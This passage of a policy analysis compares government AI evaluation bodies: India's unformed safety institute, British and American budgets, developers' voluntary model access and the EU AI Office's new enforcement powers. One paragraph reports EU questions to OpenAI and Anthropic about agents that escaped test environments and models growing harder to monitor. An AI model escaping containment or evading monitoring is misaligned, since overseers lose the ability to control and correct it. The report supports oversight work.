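The recruitment notices suggest otherwise. In May, IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) advertised a contract post leading the institute, with applications due by 2 June. The director would decide the institute's scope of work, put the hub-and-spoke model into operation and recruit a team. IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026) later advertised for a manager of the whole Safe and Trusted programme, with applications due by 21 September. One duty was to support the institute's "establishment and build-out", including its institutional design.

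The notices are better evidence than the magazine, because an employer has little reason to ask applicants to establish an institute that already exists. Shrivastava's remark in October about its formal constitution supports the same conclusion. By then the institute had a mandate, a call for partners and a group of related projects, but it was not a working evaluation body.

The institute has no publicly known director, list of selected partners, headcount or separate budget, and it is not publicly known to have evaluated any named model. It had still not been formally constituted more than 20 months after Vaishnaw announced it.

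Changes at the top of the Mission can't have helped. Its chief executive, Abhishek Singh, left the ministry, and his post stayed vacant for a time. Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO* reports that the government then gave the job to Saurabh Vijay, in addition to his existing job running the authority for India's national identity numbers. The Mission's chief operating officer has also changed since the January 2025 announcement. A new director would therefore report to a chief executive who also runs another large organisation.

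A shortage of computers is a less likely cause of the delay. The Mission has arranged access to more than 38,000 graphics processors, at an average price that Business Standard puts at nearly 115 rupees per processor-hour. At that rate, running 100 of them non-stop for a week would cost about 1.9 million rupees, or 0.002% of the Mission's budget. South Korea's institute has about 40 such processors and has still tested dozens of models.

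Those processors would let India test its own models and foreign open-weight ones. They would not help with closed models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which run on computers that the developer or its suppliers control. To test closed models, the institute would need the developer's permission, and to test them before release, it would also need staff ready to start immediately.

### Reach, languages and cost

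Language coverage is the strongest reason to spread the work among partners. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Bengali, or give sound medical advice in Hindi and poor advice in Odia. Translated tests alone will miss some of these failures, because insults, religious references and common frauds differ from place to place. Universities across India have people with the language skills and local knowledge to find them, whom an office in Delhi would struggle to hire.

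Rudra Chaudhuri of the policy initiative Global Innovation Square writes in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* that officials and executives constantly ask whether models are safe and useful in Indian conditions. He says no Indian body exists solely to test models for Indian users and give independent answers. He adds that the armed forces need tests they can trust for uses from payroll to targeting, and should not rely only on the company that sold the system.

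Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the October conference where Shrivastava also spoke that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Chaudhuri writes that work on Indian benchmarks is under way, and both accounts can be true if none is finished. On what should follow, Chaudhuri makes the better point that a benchmark is of limited use without an institution to run it on new models.

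The second funding round drew about 400 proposals, which also suggests that a network could reach far beyond Delhi. But that number is better evidence of interest than of ability to test frontier models well, and the committee selected only about one proposal in 80.

The third attraction is low cost. Partners already have buildings, laboratories and staff, so the government doesn't have to build a large institute before work begins. But the hub can't be very small if it has to choose partners, write contracts, allocate tasks, check methods, protect secrets and combine results, so the total cost will be higher than the grants alone.

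### What could go wrong between the hub and its partners

Partners may measure the same thing differently. Suppose two cells each give a model 100 dangerous requests, the first in Marathi and the second in Kannada. In both languages the model refuses 70, gives a vague partial answer to 20 and fully answers 10. If the first cell counts partial answers as safe and the second counts them as unsafe, they will report safety rates of 90% and 70% respectively. A reader would conclude that the model was less safe in Kannada, although it behaved the same way in both languages.

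The hub could prevent this by giving every cell the same instructions, scoring rules and software. Britain's Inspect would be suitable software and is free to use. The hub would also need people to re-grade a sample of each cell's answers, because automated graders varied in reliability from one language to another in Singapore's multilingual exercise. This is feasible but requires a competent technical team at the centre before the partners start.

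Slow contracting is a less hypothetical problem. The partner call closed in July 2025, and the next autumn there was still no public list of partners. Some of the delay must come from the lack of a director and the institute's unsettled scope, but the hub-and-spoke structure also adds steps. Each partner must agree on money, staff, ownership and confidentiality, whereas an institute with its own employees can settle most of this when it hires them.

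Companies and startups can bring skills that universities lack, but some also sell AI systems or testing services. A startup might examine a competitor's model, or recommend a test that only its own product can perform. The eligibility rules on the call's web page require technical expertise, suitable infrastructure and no legal disqualification, but do not mention conflicts of interest. The institute could ask partners to declare their customers and investors, and give any sensitive test to a cell with nothing to gain from the result.

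The design's main weakness is that it would be slow to carry out urgent tests. Britain's institute was able to report on Mythos Preview within days because it had experienced staff, tests ready to run and early access. India's hub would first have to find a suitable cell, clear it to see the model and persuade the developer to trust an organisation it might never have worked with. A developer would probably prefer working with one team in Delhi to working with several cells.

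India could keep the partners for slower work and build a small permanent team at the hub to test new models. IndiaAI's notice for the director allows for this, since the duties include overseeing red-teaming and model evaluations and recruiting researchers and engineers. The cells could prepare language tests in advance, and the central team could run them when a model arrived. This would preserve most of the network's reach but require a larger hub than supporters of the hub-and-partner arrangement may want.

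Chaudhuri wants the government to treat the institute as seriously as its Atomic Energy Commission and its space agency, rather than as another administrative unit inside a ministry. Those organisations had to build technology, so the comparison exaggerates the resources an evaluation body needs. He is more persuasive about leadership. A respected scientist in charge could recruit good people, impose common methods on the cells and persuade developers to listen, all of which the institute needs before a grand headquarters.

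### Outside the international network

India is not on the published list of members of the international network of AI institutes. The simplest explanation is timing, since the network began work two months before India announced its own institute. India had joined the ministerial statement in Seoul, but not the separate statement that led to the network.

Timing does not fully explain why India has stayed out of the network. Kenya became a member even though the network's lists name no host body for it, so membership cannot have strictly required an established institute. India's government may have preferred to wait until its institute existed, or it may not have wanted to join a group in which richer countries had already set much of the agenda. Neither IndiaAI's announcement of the institute nor its call for partners mentions the network, and there is no public evidence that India applied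 or that the members turned it away.

India seems unlikely to be against cooperation in general. The governance guidelines recommend that the institute work with international bodies, and its director will represent it abroad. Shrivastava said in October that talks on AI safety rules should include India and other countries, not only the United States and China. Chaudhuri notes that India already has a say in most of the forums where standards are emerging, but argues that it has little influence without test results to support its positions.

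India did not take part in the network's multilingual tests, even though they included Telugu, a language spoken mainly in southern India. Canada contributed tests in Telugu. Indian researchers can read the network's published guidance whether or not India joins. But the members choose which languages and harms to cover in joint tests, and India will have little influence over those choices until it has an institute that can take part.

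## How far money, model access and legal powers explain the differences

India's national AI programme has a budget of about 104 billion rupees but no working evaluation body, while six technical evaluators in South Korea evaluated 42 models in 16 months. Such differences could come from the host institution, but also from money, access to models or legal powers.

### The British and American budgets

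Britain and the United States offer the best test of whether money explains the differences, because both evaluate frontier models and have published budget figures. Press accounts disagree, however, about the size of the funding gap. Transformer reports that the British institute has "almost six times" the funding of the American centre, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

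In its spending plans, DSIT (2025) allotted the British institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that, or £240 million in total. The American centre gets $10 million a year from Congress, or $15 million for 2026 if half of its two-year, $10 million loan counts as income. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, the British budget is larger by these multiples:

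| British budget | US budget without the loan ($10 million) | US budget with half the loan ($15 million) |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (about $88 million) | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| £60 million (about $80 million) | 8.0 | 5.3 |

Transformer's figure is consistent with dividing £66 million by $15 million, and the Associated Press' with dividing £60 million by $10 million. Neither outlet explains its calculation, but the loan probably explains most of the difference. Leaving it out raises the multiple by half at any exchange rate, while using the later British budget instead of the earlier one lowers it by only about a tenth.

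The money may not have been a loan. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) describes $10 million for the American institute as an investment, and in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response* the congresswoman Haley Stevens calls it a "one-time grant". Transformer probably counts this money. If so, the fund awarded it in July 2024, and the institute may have spent some of it before fiscal 2026. The higher multiple is therefore the better guide to what each body can rely on from year to year. Neither multiple includes the extra £120 million that the Treasury promised in October 2026.

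### What the money bought

Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. With almost six times the money, it would have nearly twice as much to spend per employee, money it could use for computing, contractors and research grants.

The number of tests does not rise with budget. Britain has a far larger budget than the American centre or South Korea, but it reports more than 30 tested models, while the American centre reports more than 40 evaluations and South Korea 42. These counts measure work poorly because a brief automated test counts as much as an attack on a simulated company network that took months to build. Money probably affects the depth of testing more than the number of models tested. An institute that rents some of its servers, for example, would struggle to build and run Britain's network simulations.

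Japan is harder to reconcile with the idea that money explains most of the differences. According to a Korean legislator's figures, its institute has more than three times the American centre's budget and about two-thirds of Britain's, but it is not publicly known to have tested a frontier model before release. Some of the money came from a recent supplementary budget and may not have had time to produce results.

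More money would not necessarily bring influence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told the publication Transformer that with $20 million a year the American centre could do roughly what it does now, but a little better. The British institute has connections that a larger budget would not provide. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became its interim director.

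### Credit in developers' system cards

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. This count is Transformer's own and is unconfirmed. If it is right, the British institute finds flaws that developers consider worth acknowledging, but the cards are weak evidence that the American centre finds fewer.

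The developer writes the card and decides whom to credit. Anthropic's account of the outside tests on Mythos Preview, for example, did not name the British institute.

Secrecy may also hide more of the American work. The centre's agreements allow classified tests, and a finding about weapons could go to the company and the security agencies without being made public. The two cards date from about the time the administration stopped the centre from publishing its own assessments. It isn't known whether that order affected what companies could say about the centre's work.

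A list of vulnerabilities also favours red teams that break through safeguards over teams that measure how well a model can hack. The latter produce a score, which may be just as useful to a government but would not appear on the list. To compare the two bodies fairly, outsiders would need all their findings, the severity of each flaw, and the time and access each team had.

### How voluntary access works

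A voluntary arrangement usually starts when a government and a developer sign an agreement to work together. This does not guarantee access to any particular model, as the Japanese and South Korean institutes found after signing with American developers. The developer decides, model by model, whether to share and on what terms, and it can legally decline. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, credited "trusted relationships" for its ability to test "a range of models", according to Mint, though that is not necessarily every model.

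Developers have practical reasons to agree to government testing. Government testers may know about threats that a company does not, and a flaw is cheaper to fix before release. A respected outside test can reassure customers, and companies may hope that cooperation will make compulsory tests seem unnecessary. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations in 2024 that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This anecdotal evidence suggests that competence helps an evaluator gain access. OpenAI has also urged American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

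European law now gives developers another reason to accept outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, says the AI Act requires companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Private firms can also do these tests, so the requirement does not guarantee work for government institutes.

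A country without its own frontier developers needs cooperation from both a foreign developer and that developer's home government to test a frontier model. Earlier in 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. After that ban, Anthropic had good reason to comply when the White House reportedly only asked it, in September, to keep a model from foreign testers. Britain's institute went without Mythos 5.1 even though its host, budget and record of good work had not changed.

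Some countries can partly fall back on domestic developers. South Korea can test its own companies' models, and France could seek an agreement with the French developer Mistral without involving Washington. But neither country would learn much that way about an American model with new and dangerous abilities.

An institute's ability to warn anyone before a model's release therefore depends largely on its access to the model. Even with access, its warnings may not reach the public. The American centre, for example, has tested unreleased models but no longer publishes its assessments.

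### The EU AI Office: an evaluator inside a regulator

None of the eight national evaluation bodies can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so such a power cannot explain the differences among them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, by contrast combines evaluation with legal enforcement. The Centre for Future Generations considered it an outlier in 2024. The Commission had designed the office around the AI Act and only later gave it the duties of a safety institute.

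The office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model to check whether the provider is obeying the law or to investigate systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand technical access, including to source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedures, in force since 10 August, which give companies the right to respond in writing to preliminary findings.

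Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned all three measures on 11 September when asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

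The office has a small staff for this task. In July 2026 it had 145 employees, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, mostly with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

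Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU AI Office was expanding by 38 people, but Soares makes clear that this was a proposal and still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with these extra staff, the safety and compliance teams would have a combined 110 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

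So far the office has used its new powers mainly to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents providers. One set of requests covered safety, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

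On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Companies must report serious incidents to the office, and Virkkunen told journalists that both had done so. But she acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report is of limited help when the company is unaware of an incident.

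By early December the office was not publicly known to have evaluated a model under Article 92, restricted one or fined a provider. That is a modest record for four months, though Virkkunen said in November that staff were still analysing the first replies and that formal investigations were possible. Uuk describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories urge the EU to proceed to evaluations, market removal and fines if necessary. They also call for it to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves.

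Despite its legal authority, the office shared other evaluation bodies' recruitment problems and was also slow to fill its senior scientific posts. By August 2026, more than two years after its launch, it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that a panel of 60 independent experts had recently met for the first time.

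One reasonable argument for keeping evaluation separate from enforcement is that a developer may tell an evaluator that cannot fine it about a flaw it would hide from an official who can. The Centre for Future Generations worried about this loss of trust and suggested that a new scientific institution might do the evaluations better. But a company can simply refuse such an evaluator, whereas refusing the AI Office could lead to a fine or loss of access to the European market. The EU could get some of both advantages by having independent scientists run the tests and officials decide on penalties, which Article 92 already allows.

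Using these powers is also politically risky. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission may therefore hesitate to recall an American model. It would also have less leverage over a company that does not plan to sell a model in Europe.

### What a comparison of so few bodies can show

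In most of these countries, the evaluation body's host, its budget and national politics changed together. In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government provided the institute's host, money and political backing. The Centre for Future Generations attributed the institute's pace partly to Sunak's support. If his interest produced both the money and the short chain of command, it is impossible to tell from Britain's results which of the two mattered more.

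The effects also reinforce one another. A well-funded institute can hire good testers, whose work persuades developers to share models. Working with those models gives the testers more experience and helps attract recruits. An advantage that began with money could later appear to come from model access, or from the type of organisation that houses the institute.

Eight national cases are too few to separate these influences. Even four yes-or-no questions about each body (whether it sits in a ministry, has a large budget, gets early access to models and has steady political support) allow 16 combinations of answers, so at least half would have no example. Hosts also vary by more than whether they are ministries, and several types of host appear in only one country.

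Changes within one country are more informative, because more of the background stays the same. The American centre was still in NIST, with a $10 million appropriation, when the administration stopped publication of its model assessments. South Korea's institute published little for 18 months and then promised much greater openness, under the same host and director. These cases show that a body's performance can change a great deal without a change of host. The host may still matter, since another might have resisted the American order or published Korean results sooner.

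Unpublished work also makes these bodies hard to rank. The American centre may have produced excellent assessments since June 2026, and South Korea's institute may have found serious flaws in the models whose results it kept private. A ranking based on public reports would partly measure how willing governments and developers are to disclose results. It would also probably miss some of the most important findings, because secrecy rules and company objections are most likely to keep those unpublished.

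A fairer comparison would have several institutes test the same version of a model for the same amount of time and publish all their results. The international network's multilingual exercise came close to this, but each country worked in different languages and the aim was to improve the methods, not to rank the institutes.
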